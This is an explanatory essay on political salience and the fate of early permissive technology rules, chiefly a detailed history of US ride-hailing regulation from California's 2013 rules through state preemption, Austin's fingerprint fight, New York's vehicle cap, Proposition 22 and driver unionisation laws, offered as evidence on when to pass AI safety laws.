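# Early permissive rules for drones, self-driving cars, sidewalk robots and ride-hailing, and the timing of AI safety laws

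## What political salience is, and how early rules can last or fall

Governments often write the first rules for a new technology before most voters have noticed it. Many of these rules are permissive, meaning that a legislature or agency lets the technology operate with few conditions. In the 2010s, American lawmakers and regulators did this for ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft, hobby drones, self-driving cars and the small robots that carry food along sidewalks. Accidents and disputes later drew public attention to these technologies, and officials had to decide whether to keep the early rules.

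Legislators now face a similar choice over AI safety laws, which require the companies that build the most capable AI models to take steps such as testing for risks and reporting incidents. People who want such laws disagree about whether to pass them while few voters are watching or wait until many are. What happened to earlier permissive rules is some of the best evidence on that question.

Political salience is how much an issue matters to voters and how much attention the press and politicians give it. A low-salience window is the period in which firms and officials know about a technology but the wider public does not yet argue about it. Salience differs from opinion, since many people can want AI to slow down without ranking it near the top of their worries. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported a poll in which 64% of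 Americans held that view. But when Gallup (2026) asked adults each month from January to July to name the country's most important problem, no more than 1% in any month answered "advancement of computers/technology". In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration. The comparison is rough because the two polls were months apart and Gallup's category is only the nearest match to AI.

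### How researchers measure salience

Gallup's "most important problem" question is the usual measure, and it has the great merit of a record going back to the 1940s. Its main flaw is that it mixes two things. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, separated them with a simple formula. For person *i* and issue *j*, the size of an "important problem" is

*b*ᵢⱼ × |*S*ᵢⱼ − *Q*ⱼ|

where *b* is the weight the person gives the issue, *S* is the policy or outcome the person wants, and *Q* is the one the person has. (Wlezien also allows an exponent on the gap.) The person names whichever issue has the largest product.

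Suppose a voter gives driverless cars a weight of 0.1 and the economy a weight of 0.3, and the gap is 4 for driverless cars and 1 for the economy. Multiplying weight by gap gives 0.4 for driverless cars and 0.3 for the economy, so she names driverless cars. If a recession then widens the economic gap to 2, the economy scores 0.6 and she names it instead, though she cares about driverless cars as much as before. Wlezien found this pattern in American data for 1973 to 2000, with mentions of the economy rising when economic indicators worsened.

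Rewording the question helps only a little. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that asking for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" produced strikingly similar answers. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) did find more concern about global warming and the environment with a new version of the question. Answers to open questions also vary widely. In the surveys behind WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, only 6.1% to 7.5% of respondents gave even the most common term, "inflation". Even a bitter dispute over delivery robots in one city will therefore get almost no mentions.

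News counts pick up smaller issues. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) counted *New York Times* stories from 1995 to August 2020 with terms such as "Ebola" or "swine flu" in the headline or opening paragraph. They ran the same search on the *Congressional Record*, which prints what members say on the floor of Congress. Comparing the two counts separates press attention from politicians' attention. But a national newspaper can miss a fight in a city council, and one newspaper no longer represents the rest because, as the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2021) points out in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, outlets now often cover different stories entirely, rather than the same stories with different slants. A count also doesn't show cause and effect, since coverage may raise public concern or simply follow it, as Alex Kustov and James Dennison (2024) note on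 the political science site Good Authority.

Search volume, the third common measure, comes mostly from Google Trends. It is quick and available down to the level of a state or city. Google reports it as an index from 0 to 100, scaled to the peak within the place and period the user selects, so a score of 100 may stand for a small number of searches. The index also includes searches made out of curiosity or for shopping along with those made out of concern. For example, most people who search for "Uber" probably want a ride.

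Each measure of salience has different flaws, so a rise is most believable when press coverage, official statements and some sign of public interest increase together. Dennison (2019), in *A review of public issue salience*, calls the concept underspecified and at times contradictory.

### Why firms do well when few people watch

Low salience affects who wins political disputes. Culpepper made this case in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. A hostile takeover is the purchase of a company against its managers' wishes. Workers can lose their jobs and managers their control, yet the public seldom follows the subject, and parties and legislatures largely leave it alone. Culpepper sums up the finding in the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics* by writing that "business power goes down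 as political salience goes up".

When the public pays little attention to an issue, firms influence the rules through their expertise. Officials writing a technical rule turn to people who understand the industry, most of whom work in it. Governments often pass the question to a committee on which firms have seats, and reporters rely on businesspeople for explanations. Politicians gain no votes by objecting. Once the public starts to care, technical knowledge counts for less, and politicians have to think about the next election. In Culpepper's account, groups with little money make the public care mainly through press coverage.

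The theory seems to fit new technologies, since their makers know far more about them than any regulator does. But Culpepper's evidence concerns company takeovers, and firms can also win fights that draw wide public attention. When Swiss voters considered an inheritance tax, a united business lobby argued that it would destroy small and medium-sized companies and helped turn opinion against it. Organised labour can also gain from deals that draw little attention, as Danish unions have.

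Scholars also disagree about where salience comes from. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, hold that it is socially constructed and not a fixed property of a subject. Culpepper agrees that this is often true but thinks that some subjects, such as immigration and income tax, are characteristically salient. Morgan and Ibsen's view seems the better guide for new technologies. Most people have no settled feelings about sidewalk robots, so a union, a company or a mayor may be able to start the dispute when it suits them. Companies with popular apps have a particular advantage because they can send a political appeal straight to their customers.

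### How attention rises and fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in public attention to domestic problems. In the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public is not. In the second stage, the public becomes alarmed, often after dramatic events, and is optimistic that government can solve the problem quickly. In the third, people learn what a solution would require, including giving up benefits that many of them enjoy. Interest then declines as they grow discouraged or bored. In the long post-problem stage, attention returns only now and then.

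Downs thought a problem was most likely to follow this path when it hurts a minority, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful group, and it no longer excites people. Ride-hailing drivers' pay fits this description fairly well, because drivers are few compared with riders, and riders like low fares.

Downs wrote that the agencies and programs governments create at the peak of the cycle almost always persist after attention has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of the 1960s War on Poverty, but by 1981 the federal government had dismantled both the office and its successor. A broader test gave results closer to his view. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) coded 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organizations between 1933 and 1982. In the five policy areas where it could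 compare the decades before and after a peak, activity averaged 66% higher afterwards. However, the study counted organizations, and an agency can survive while its policy changes completely.

Downs says little about what causes public alarm. Political scientists call such a cause a focusing event, a term from John Kingdon's 1984 book on agenda-setting. Thomas Birkland defined it more precisely in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In his account, such an event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a definable area or community, or reveals that such harm is possible, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same moment. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand which ones will matter.

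A driverless car hitting a pedestrian meets every part of this definition, but a slow fall in drivers' earnings meets almost none of it, and officials learn about the fall through statistics and complaints.

Attention does not guarantee a new law. DeLeo and colleagues contrast the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, with school shootings, which draw much political attention but seldom change policy. On heavily contested subjects, each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem. They also cite research that opportunities for change tend to follow several events rather than one, and stress that these opportunities are short. A law that follows a disaster may only fund existing programs.

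### The difficulty of steering a technology early or late

Attention tends to come late, when a technology may already be hard to change. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can steer it easily but does not know what harm it will do. Later the harm is clear, but the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can easily correct once they find a mistake.

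In a 1980 essay, the political theorist Langdon Winner stressed the value of acting early. He wrote that "the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" a society introduces a technique or system. Leach (2026) quotes this passage in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* to explain why she studies early Senate hearings on AI. After that first time, choices become fixed in equipment, investment and habit. Collingridge adds that people must make the early choices with limited knowledge of the technology's effects.

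Legal scholars call the tendency of technology to change faster than law the "pacing problem". Carp (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, lists the usual responses: slow the technology down, leave the old rules alone, or try to regulate for the future. He argues that each can obstruct a useful technology. Rules written for the future may commit an industry to the wrong design, and keeping the old rules leaves firms unsure what is legal and the public unsure what is safe. Carp prefers what he calls planned adaptive regulation, which accepts that the first rule will be imperfect and includes ways to revise it.

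### Two predictions

These ideas support two opposite forecasts for a permissive early rule.

The first is lock-in. Once a legislature permits a technology, firms invest in it, customers come to rely on it, and workers take jobs that depend on it, so all of them could lose from repeal. Preemption, the power of a higher level of government to bar a lower one from making its own rules, can strengthen the effect. In 2016 Uber and Lyft left Austin, Texas, after voters there kept a requirement for fingerprint checks on drivers. The next year the state legislature took control of ride-hailing rules and ended the city's requirement, and the companies came back. This kind of preemption prevents opponents from winning restrictions in cities, where they would probably succeed first. If lock-in is right, a rule will survive even a serious accident, perhaps with some new duties attached.

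The backlash forecast also begins with a rule passed quietly. Few voters knew of it, so few feel any loyalty to it. When a focusing event raises salience, business influence falls, as Culpepper predicts, and politicians who want to act quickly repeal the weak law or replace it with a strict one. If this forecast is right, reversals should cluster in the months after well-publicized incidents.

Both forecasts could be right at different times. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which a "policy monopoly" controls both how people define an issue and who has access to the institutions that decide it. Policy can stay stable for years under such a monopoly, then change sharply when it breaks down. A rule's survival through five calm years is therefore only weak evidence that it will last.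 Cases in which salience rose and the rule's opponents had a real chance to undo it provide better evidence.

Agencies can also respond if they have delegated authority, which is power a statute gives them to write, tighten or suspend rules without a new law. California's legislature gave its Department of Motor Vehicles this power over self-driving cars in 2012. In October 2023, after a robotaxi from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. Such actions may reduce pressure to amend the statute, so a law can look stable while the conditions under it change a good deal.

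The table lists four possible outcomes for the core permission, so that cases can be compared. Its example is an imaginary state law that lets driverless cars carry passengers without a permit.

| Outcome | What happens to the early rule | In the imaginary state |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The permission stands and firms gain no significant new duties | Cars still need no permit |
| Kept with duties added (layering) | The permission stands and lawmakers or agencies put new duties on top | Cars still need no permit, but firms must report every crash |
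| Narrowed | The permission survives for fewer users, places or uses | Cars need no permit except on freeways, where the state bars them |
| Reversed | Lawmakers repeal or replace the permission itself | Every car needs a human driver |

Layering is the outcome most open to argument. Someone who cares whether the technology may operate at all will count it as lock-in, while someone who cares about safety conditions may see a permissive rule that gradually became strict. How demanding the added duties are matters more than how many there are.

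Ride-hailing is included here, even though a person drives the car, because it has the longest record of mass use under permissive rules, and so the most time for either forecast to come true. Nevada passed a law for self-driving cars in 2011, three years before Colorado passed the first state ride-hailing law. But few driverless cars carried paying passengers before the 2020s, whereas ride-hailing already had millions of riders, a large workforce and well-funded opponents by the mid-2010s.

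## Ride-hailing: how 48 US states passed laws by 2017

Ride-hailing firms began building that base of riders before any state had a law for them. American cities had regulated taxis in earnest since the 1930s, and most large ones limited cabs by issuing a fixed number of permits, called medallions. Uber started in San Francisco in June 2010 as UberCab, without the taxi regulator's approval, and the regulator ordered it to stop. The company dropped "Cab" from its name and carried on, arguing that taxi rules did not cover its kind of business, according to *Uber and Lyft are lobbying states to prohibit local regulation* (2018) from Mobility Lab, a transport research programme of Arlington County, Virginia. In 2012 Uber, Lyft and a smaller rival, Sidecar, began letting people without professional licences carry passengers in their own cars.

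The firms did much the same in other cities. They gave new customers free rides, paid drivers to sign up, and often promised to cover the fines when inspectors caught a driver without a permit. Pennsylvania's utilities commission sought $11.3 million from Uber for more than 120,000 violations and settled for $3.5 million in 2017. In Philadelphia, where a separate authority impounded drivers' cars, Uber grew to more than 12,000 drivers while still operating illegally. These figures come from *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018), a report for the National Employment Law Project and the Partnership for Working Families, which both campaign for workers. The report is openly hostile to the companies, but it draws on lobbying records and emails between officials and lobbyists.

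Few people outside the big cities were following this. *Transportation Network Companies* (Goodin and Moran, 2017), testimony to a Texas Senate committee, cites a 2015 survey in which 15% of American adults had used a ride-hailing service and 33% had never heard of one.

### California creates a new category

California acted first, through an agency, its Public Utilities Commission. The commission regulates limousines and other cars booked in advance, while cities regulate taxis. Soon after the 2012 launches, commission staff sent Uber, Lyft and Sidecar cease-and-desist letters and fined each $20,000 for operating without authority. In December 2012 the commission opened a proceeding to decide what rules should apply. In 2013 its staff signed settlements that let all three companies keep operating during the proceeding.

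According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013), Uber argued that the commission had no power over it, partly because a recent state law exempted internet-based services. Sidecar described itself as a technology platform for carpooling, which state law also exempts. Luxor Cab, a taxi company, responded that a new way to summon a car does not change the business of driving people for money, and the California Highway Patrol took a similar view.

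The commission sided with the taxi company on jurisdiction, ruling that the firms were passenger carriers under its control, but it sided with the newcomers on almost everything else. Instead of applying its limousine rules, it created a new category, the "transportation network company", which most state laws have since copied. The California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Establishes Rules For Transportation Network Companies* (2013) lists the main duties among the 28 new rules. Each company needed a state permit, a driver training programme and a zero-tolerance policy on drugs and alcohol. It also had to run criminal background checks on drivers, have their cars inspected, and carry at least $1 million of insurance per incident, more than the commission required of limousines. Uber had already welcomed the draft rules in *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013), writing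 that they called for safeguards uberX, its low-cost service, had provided "from the start".

The decision also left San Francisco unable to regulate ride-hailing, since the state controls prebooked cars. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *The TNC Regulatory Landscape* (2017), by December 2017 the state still set no limit on vehicles per permit, and the commission had proposed not to require fingerprint checks. The commission had used its delegated authority to punish violations, however, fining Uber $7.6 million in January 2016 for failing to report data. In 2017 it opened an investigation after finding that Uber had not acted promptly on 151 of 154 complaints under the drug and alcohol policy. The commission declined to give the city the companies' annual reports, so San Francisco could not check their compliance itself.

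### From Colorado to 48 states

Colorado's legislature passed the first state ride-hailing law in 2014. The state's utilities commission had maintained that Lyft and uberX were operating illegally, and the companies faced formal complaints unless lawmakers stepped in, CBS News reported. The law put them under the commission's authority, in a separate category from taxis. It required background checks, vehicle inspections and proof of insurance, and according to Mobility Lab it barred cities and counties from adding their own rules. The law took effect on June 5, and the commission adopted temporary rules a month later (Colorado Public Utilities Commission, 2014). Georgia and Arizona rejected similar legislation the same year, according to Sentinel Colorado.

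Insurance then helped to carry the idea into other states. Personal car policies often exclude driving for a fee, so a driver who had the app on but no passenger might have no cover at all. In 2015 Uber, Lyft and a number of insurers agreed on a model bill that divided a driver's time into three periods:

- While the driver waits for a request, the policy must cover at least $50,000 per injured person, $100,000 per accident and $25,000 for property.
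- From the moment the driver accepts a ride, the minimum rises to $1 million.
- The same $1 million applies while the passenger is in the car.

In the US, states rather than cities regulate insurance, so this problem gave the companies a good reason to go to state legislatures. Borkholder and colleagues argue that in many states the companies used the insurance agreement to introduce other provisions. Some of the wording matched a 2014 model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts laws for state legislators.

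Goodin and Moran counted 33 states and the District of Columbia with ride-hailing laws in May 2016, and 43 states by March 1, 2017. Three months later the Texas A&M Transportation Institute, in *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation*, counted 48 states and the District. That total slightly overstates how close the laws came to a national framework, because a few of them covered only insurance, as Texas's did until 2017.

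### What the laws required and what they removed

Goodin and Moran read the rules in force in May 2016 in 35 jurisdictions: 33 states, the District of Columbia, and Delaware, which had a memorandum with Uber instead of a statute. Their count shows what a typical law contained.

| Provision | Jurisdictions out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Insurance for the company and its drivers | 35 |
| Background checks on drivers | 30 |
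| Zero-tolerance policy on drugs and alcohol | 26 |
| State permit for the company | 24 |
| Vehicle inspection or safety standard | 23 |
| Records of drivers and trips | 22 |
| Bar or limit on local rules | 21 |
| Limit on drivers' hours | 4 |
| Driver training programme | 3 |

Many of the common provisions were easy for the companies to meet. For example, 24 jurisdictions required an electronic receipt, which the apps already sent. Few jurisdictions adopted rules that would have changed how the firms worked, such as limits on hours.

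Background checks were the main point of conflict. Most states let the company or its contractor search criminal databases using the applicant's name and identification. Many cities wanted fingerprints, which they already required from taxi drivers, and the companies strongly opposed this. When Kansas legislators passed a bill that required checks by the state's Bureau of Investigation, Uber stopped service there. It returned within minutes after a replacement bill was signed, which let Uber run its own checks but exposed it to lawsuits if it hired ineligible drivers.

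Ride-hailing companies also fought caps on the number of cars. In March 2014, Seattle's council limited each company to 150 drivers on the road at a time. Uber, Lyft and Sidecar spent more than $1.5 million collecting 36,000 signatures for a referendum, and the mayor then negotiated a new ordinance without the cap. A city cannot impose such a cap where the state bars all local rules.

State laws could also settle whether drivers were employees, which was mostly beyond a city's power. Employees can claim protections such as the minimum wage and unemployment insurance, and Borkholder and colleagues cite estimates that these would add about 30% to the companies' operating costs. Alaska's labour department told Uber in 2015 that it had to pay workers' compensation taxes as an employer. Two years later the legislature declared that drivers were not employees. Borkholder and colleagues found that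 25 states presumed or stated the same by early 2018. Goodin and Moran had found only eight states that addressed employment status at all in 2016. New laws in 2017 explain part of the difference, but Borkholder and colleagues, who were campaigners, may also have read the statutes more broadly.

### How many states overrode their cities

Published counts of the states that preempted local ride-hailing rules differ partly because they were made at different times. Goodin and Moran reported 21 in May 2016. A year later, the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates* (2017) reported 37 that had preempted "some or all" local authority. By August 2017, according to Mobility Lab, the institute listed 33 states that explicitly preempted local rules and seven more that did so in part, 40 in total. Borkholder and colleagues reported 41 in January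 2018.

The two latest totals differ by one state. Borkholder and colleagues counted laws that limit cities "explicitly or implicitly", which would include a statute that never mentions cities but leaves them no power to act. They also published some months later, and either difference could account for the extra state. The total of 33 is lower only because it leaves out partial preemption.

Partial preemption matters in practice. New York, Pennsylvania, Maryland and Nevada all made separate arrangements for their largest urban markets, and New York City used its remaining power when driver pay became an issue. More unusually, cities in Alaska and Alabama may ban ride-hailing but may not regulate or tax it. A mayor there who wants only better background checks cannot require them and can only threaten a ban, which riders would hate.

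### Austin and House Bill 100

UberX and Lyft launched in Austin without permission in the first half of 2014, and by the autumn the council had allowed them to operate under temporary rules. Ann Kitchen, who chaired the council committee working on permanent rules, became the target of a campaign. Uber added a "Kitchen" option to its app that offered riders a horse and buggy, and tens of thousands of people signed an online petition. The council still passed an ordinance in December 2015 that required fingerprint checks, limited drivers to 12 hours in any 24, and restricted surge pricing in emergencies.

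A lobby group backed by the companies then forced a special election on a replacement ordinance. Uber and Lyft spent $8.6 million on the campaign, about $200 for each vote they won. On May 7, 2016, Austin's voters rejected the replacement, keeping the fingerprint rule. Two days later both companies shut down service in the city.

Uber and Lyft had a weaker case for leaving Austin than they claimed. Houston also required fingerprints, and Uber kept operating there, although Lyft left. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute noted in 2017 that companies were complying with fingerprint rules in both cities, and that local rules had not clearly slowed the industry's growth nationwide.

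A Republican state senator announced a ride-hailing bill the day after the Austin vote. Uber hired 26 lobbyists for the 2017 session and spent between $820,000 and $1.6 million, according to Texas disclosures, which give only a range. Austin's mayor and officials from other large cities testified against the bill. In May 2017 the legislature passed House Bill 100, which voided the ride-hailing rules of all 20 Texas cities that had them. The state law required no fingerprinting or city driver permits and set no limit on hours. By May 26 workers were putting up a tent at Uber's Austin office to welcome drivers back.

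The dispute in Austin drew about as much public attention as a licensing dispute can, and business lost there, as Culpepper's theory predicts. But the final decision belonged to legislators from all over Texas, most of whom would never face Austin's voters. Public attention therefore restrains firms only if it reaches the people with the power to decide, and preemption can move that power to a higher level of government.

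### Oregon and Greyball

Oregon's bill, whose first draft Uber wrote or helped to write, failed. It would have overridden Portland's rules on sharing trip data and on serving passengers in wheelchairs. Uber began operating illegally in Portland in 2014, agreed to suspend service while the city wrote rules, and returned legally the next year. In 2015, Uber and Lyft accounted for 30% of the lobbying contacts that Portland recorded.

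In March 2017 the *New York Times* revealed that Uber had a program called Greyball, which used app data to identify officials who might be trying to catch illegal drivers, then showed them fake cars or cancelled their rides. Portland's transport bureau audited Uber and found that in 16 days of illegal operation the company had tagged 16 officials' accounts and denied 29 ride requests from enforcement officers. Mobility Lab attributes the state bill's failure to the revelation.

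Greyball resembles Birkland's focusing events, but it had little effect outside Oregon. Uber had also used the program in Boston and Las Vegas, yet five more states passed ride-hailing laws between the start of March and June 2017. Texas passed House Bill 100 less than three months after the story broke. Portland's officials had a particular grievance because Uber had deceived them personally, and the bill they opposed was still pending, which made it much easier to stop than a law would have been to repeal. Washington State's senate let a similar bill die that year even without such a scandal at home.

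Ride-hailing companies failed to get a statewide law in Oregon in 2017 and tried again in 2019. Transportation for America's *Uber and Lyft fight local control over city streets in Oregon* (2019) describes a new preemption bill in the state house. Sources disagree about whether Oregon already had a statewide law in 2018. Mobility Lab wrote in July that it was the only state without one, while the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Transportation Network Companies* (2018) counted all 50 states in November. Mobility Lab was probably right, given the 2019 bill.

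### Why the newcomer won in the United States

Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, call the American pattern "disruptive regulation." In their account, Uber first disregarded the taxi rules, which remained law. Politicians then had to decide how to regulate a company that was already operating, and they wrote separate rules for it. This created a dual system in which taxis and ride-hailing cars offer nearly the same trip under different laws.

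In ride-hailing, the newcomer largely prevailed, which Collier and colleagues call "challenger capture". Older theories of regulatory capture, such as George Stigler's in 1971, describe established industries using regulation to keep rivals out. In Collier and colleagues' account, riders and drivers are represented mainly by "surrogates". Uber organised both groups to lobby for terms it could accept. Drivers gained less from this alliance, so plaintiffs' lawyers took their complaints to court, but had not succeeded by 2018.

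On this account, ride-hailing followed a different order from the one in the lock-in prediction, because much of the investment and habit came before the law, which then confirmed them. Legislators in 2015 were deciding whether to take away a service that some of their constituents used every week.

Ignoring the rules has not always worked elsewhere. Thelen (2018), in *Regulating Uber*, compared the United States with Germany and Sweden, using interviews, public documents and 631 newspaper articles that she coded by issue and groups involved. Taxi companies were angry in all three countries, but the fight took a different form in each.

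In Germany, taxi firms went straight to court through national associations that could act for the whole country. In September 2014 a court issued a nationwide injunction against Uber, and a Frankfurt ruling the following March effectively ended UberPop, the service that used unlicensed drivers. Uber never had time to recruit enough drivers to bring down prices and win loyal customers. Sweden had already deregulated its taxis, so Uber grew more easily there, and the main dispute became one over tax. Taxi operators, unions and the tax authorities agreed that Uber drivers should pay the same taxes as everyone else. Sweden got rid of UberPop and adjusted its taxi rules so that licensed Uber drivers could continue.

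In the United States, hundreds of cities and the state legislatures made the decisions on ride-hailing, and they competed for a popular service. Thelen cites Collier and colleagues, who found that most bills won more than 70% support from both parties. She also argues that earlier regulation cannot explain the result, since Germany and the United States both began with tightly controlled taxi markets.

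Her German case counts against the expectation that quiet politics favours a new technology. The dispute there moved away from voters into courts and agencies, and the newcomer lost to a better organised taxi industry. Three countries are too few to settle the point, and a German court might have enforced the licensing law however much publicity the case received. But low public attention seems to help whichever industry has the stronger position inside the relevant institutions, and that may not be the new firm.

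### When the company raises salience itself

Uber often wanted more public attention. Its founder, Travis Kalanick, believed that people who had tried the service would defend it wherever government had to listen to them, and colleagues called this "Travis' law". In September 2013 riders flooded Seattle's council members with phone calls. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap in 2015, Uber added a "De Blasio" tab to its app that let users object, and the city shelved the plan that July. Before a vote in Miami-Dade County in January 2016, every rider in the area got an email with the subject line "Save Uber in Miami-Dade" and a link to their own commissioner. The chair of the county board withdrew his stricter proposal.

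These campaigns worked partly because Uber framed the debate. In almost every case that Borkholder and colleagues examined, officials were considering how to regulate the service, but riders heard that they might lose it. *When Uber Came to Town*, in *Dissent*, reports that an official in Washington, DC, said Uber had made the city administration look like "dinosaurs". Thelen found the same contrast in American debates, which often set innovation against stifling regulation and so made it hard for politicians to side with regulation.

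Raising salience also had a drawback for the companies. *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025), a study of state policy from 2012 to 2019, found that mobilising users was associated with a higher chance that a state would legalise ride-hailing, but also with stricter rules to protect riders. Ordinary lobbying did not have this double effect. The study used an instrumental variable, a statistical method meant to separate cause from coincidence, which depends on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

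Press coverage of rider safety made the campaigns less effective at winning legal status and more likely to bring strict rules. The campaigns did more to bring about both legal status and strict rules where legislators faced closer elections. They were also associated with tougher rules that states passed later, so companies accepting strict rules in exchange for legalisation may not fully explain the pattern. The extra strictness appeared only when users could change the message they sent to lawmakers, which suggests that some riders asked for things the company had not intended.

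Riders had less reason to write about drivers' legal status. Borkholder and colleagues found no public hearing on the 2017 bills in Florida and Texas at which legislators or the companies had raised the issue. Both states passed laws that made it harder for drivers to claim they were employees. In Oregon, one of the ride-hailing bill's chief sponsors later introduced an amendment to make drivers employees, possibly because nobody had considered the question when Uber supplied the bill's draft.

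## Ride-hailing after 2017: driver pay, unions and passenger safety

Most state legislatures barely discussed drivers' pay when they passed their ride-hailing laws, but pay soon became a public issue. New York City acted first. It had kept more power over the industry than most American cities, and it had already tried once to limit the number of cars.

### New York City's two attempts at a cap

When New York City shelved its first proposed cap on for-hire vehicles in July 2015, Uber agreed in return to share previously private data, according to The Nation's *Uber Wins a Battle With New York, Now It's War*. The City Council passed a cap in August 2018, the first in any major US city according to Reuters' *New York City votes to cap Uber, Lyft vehicle licenses* (2018). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 147* (2018) barred the Taxi and Limousine Commission from issuing new for-hire vehicle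 licences for 12 months. Wheelchair-accessible vehicles were exempt, and drivers who already had licences kept them, according to NYC TLC's *No new FHV vehicle licenses for one year* (2018). The council's package also called for minimum pay, which the commission set that December at $17.22 an hour after expenses.

*The politics of platform capitalism* (Seidl, 2022) traces the different results in 2015 and 2018 to the coalitions on each side. Seidl used discourse network analysis, which records the arguments groups make in public and links groups that share them. In 2015 Uber and its allies brought riders and technology advocates together by arguing that a cap would hold back innovation and leave people outside Manhattan with fewer rides. In 2018 supporters of the cap talked about drivers' earnings and traffic congestion, concerns that taxi drivers, unions and city officials shared. When the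 package passed, the New York City Mayor's Office (2018) described it in a press release as "putting hardworking New Yorkers ahead of corporations".

Better arguments may not be the only reason the cap passed in 2018, because conditions had also become worse. The city had about 63,000 for-hire vehicles in 2015 and more than 100,000 by 2018. Drivers' incomes had fallen, and the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' group, counted six driver suicides in the months before the vote. These deaths attracted sudden attention, which a slow fall in earnings rarely does. Many existing drivers could also easily support the cap, since it protected them from new competitors.

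Local Law 147 gave the commission authority over new licences after the first year, and in 2019 the commission used it to extend the one-year pause without another council vote.

### California makes drivers employees, and voters reverse it

In California the main dispute was over whether drivers were employees. The state's supreme court adopted a strict test in 2018, in a case about the delivery company Dynamex, and legislators wrote it into statute the next year with Assembly Bill 5, or AB 5. A worker counts as an employee unless the company can show all of the following:

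- The company does not control how the worker does the job.
- The work is outside the company's usual business.
- The worker runs an independent business of the same kind.

Uber and Lyft had particular trouble showing that driving passengers was outside their usual business. They described themselves as technology companies, an argument the state's utilities commission had already rejected in 2013. The companies did not reclassify their drivers, and the state sued. In August 2020 a judge ordered them to comply. Both threatened to stop service in California, as they had done in Austin. They dropped the threat when an appeals court put the order on hold.

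Uber, Lyft and the delivery companies DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates spent more than $200 million to support Proposition 22, a ballot measure that about 59% of voters approved in November 2020. *The Tip of the Spear* (2026), an Oxford master's thesis on ride-hailing labour laws, calls this the largest single-issue political expenditure ever.

Proposition 22 made drivers independent contractors by statute, with some benefits. It guaranteed them 120% of the minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a ride and finishing it, so they earned nothing while waiting for requests. It also required a seven-eighths vote in each house of the legislature to amend the law, so six of the 40 senators can block a change.

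The backlash therefore left Uber and Lyft with more legal protection in California than they had before, because the commission's 2013 rules had not settled whether drivers were employees. The result also counts against Culpepper's claim that business loses power as public attention grows, since business won one of the most expensive and prominent campaigns in the state's history. The companies had far more money than the unions, and many riders expected to pay more or lose the service if drivers became employees.

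Opponents challenged Proposition 22 in *Castellanos v. State of California*. The state supreme court upheld it in July 2024, ruling that voters could exclude drivers from workers' compensation even though the state constitution gives the legislature power over that system. But in 2023 an appeals court had removed a clause that treated any law letting an organisation represent drivers as an amendment, which would have needed the seven-eighths vote. Without the clause, legislators could give drivers a right to unionise by an ordinary majority.

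### From Seattle's ordinance to state union laws

The idea of a union for drivers who remain contractors had started in Seattle. Uber defeated the city's cap in 2014, and an Uber executive later told the thesis's author of writing some of the replacement law with no experience in drafting regulation. Council members then turned to working conditions because they thought Uber would find it harder to rally riders against better treatment of drivers. They worked with the local branch of the Teamsters union, which had long represented taxi drivers who were also contractors. In December 2015 the council passed the first US city law that let contractors bargain collectively.

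Contractors who bargain together over pay risk breaking federal antitrust law, which can treat them as competing businesses fixing prices. The US Supreme Court made an exception in *Parker v. Brown* (1943) for arrangements that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises. Seattle tried to qualify for it by requiring the city to approve any contract. Uber and Lyft refused to hand over the lists of drivers that the union needed, and the US Chamber of Commerce sued the city. In May 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Washington State had never clearly authorised this kind of bargaining.

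The Teamsters then settled for direct regulation. In 2019 Seattle announced a package of minimum pay, benefits and a way for drivers to appeal when a company removed them from its app. Washington's legislature passed a similar statewide package, House Bill 2076, in 2022. The law also benefited the companies by stopping Seattle from adding its own rules.

The court objected to a city acting without the state's authority, so a state could avoid the problem by authorising and supervising the bargaining itself. Union lawyers in Massachusetts drafted a law on that basis. In June 2024 the state's attorney general settled a lawsuit over drivers' status. The settlement set a minimum of $32.50 an hour for time on trips but let the companies keep treating drivers as contractors. That November, voters approved Question 3, which gave drivers bargaining rights. In May 2026 drivers voted to form a union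 of 70,000 members, the largest new private-sector union in the state's history.

California followed in 2025 with AB 1340, which lets drivers unionise without becoming employees. Legislators paired it with Senate Bill 371, an insurance bill that Uber wanted. CalMatters' *Uber passed an insurance law in California* (2026) explains that this bill cut the cover a company must carry for crashes caused by drivers with too little insurance or none. The minimum fell from $1 million to $60,000 per injured person and $300,000 per crash. Uber had told lawmakers that insurance costs were rising. In May 2026 the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog reported that Uber mostly insures itself through a subsidiary and accused it of misleading lawmakers, which Uber denies.

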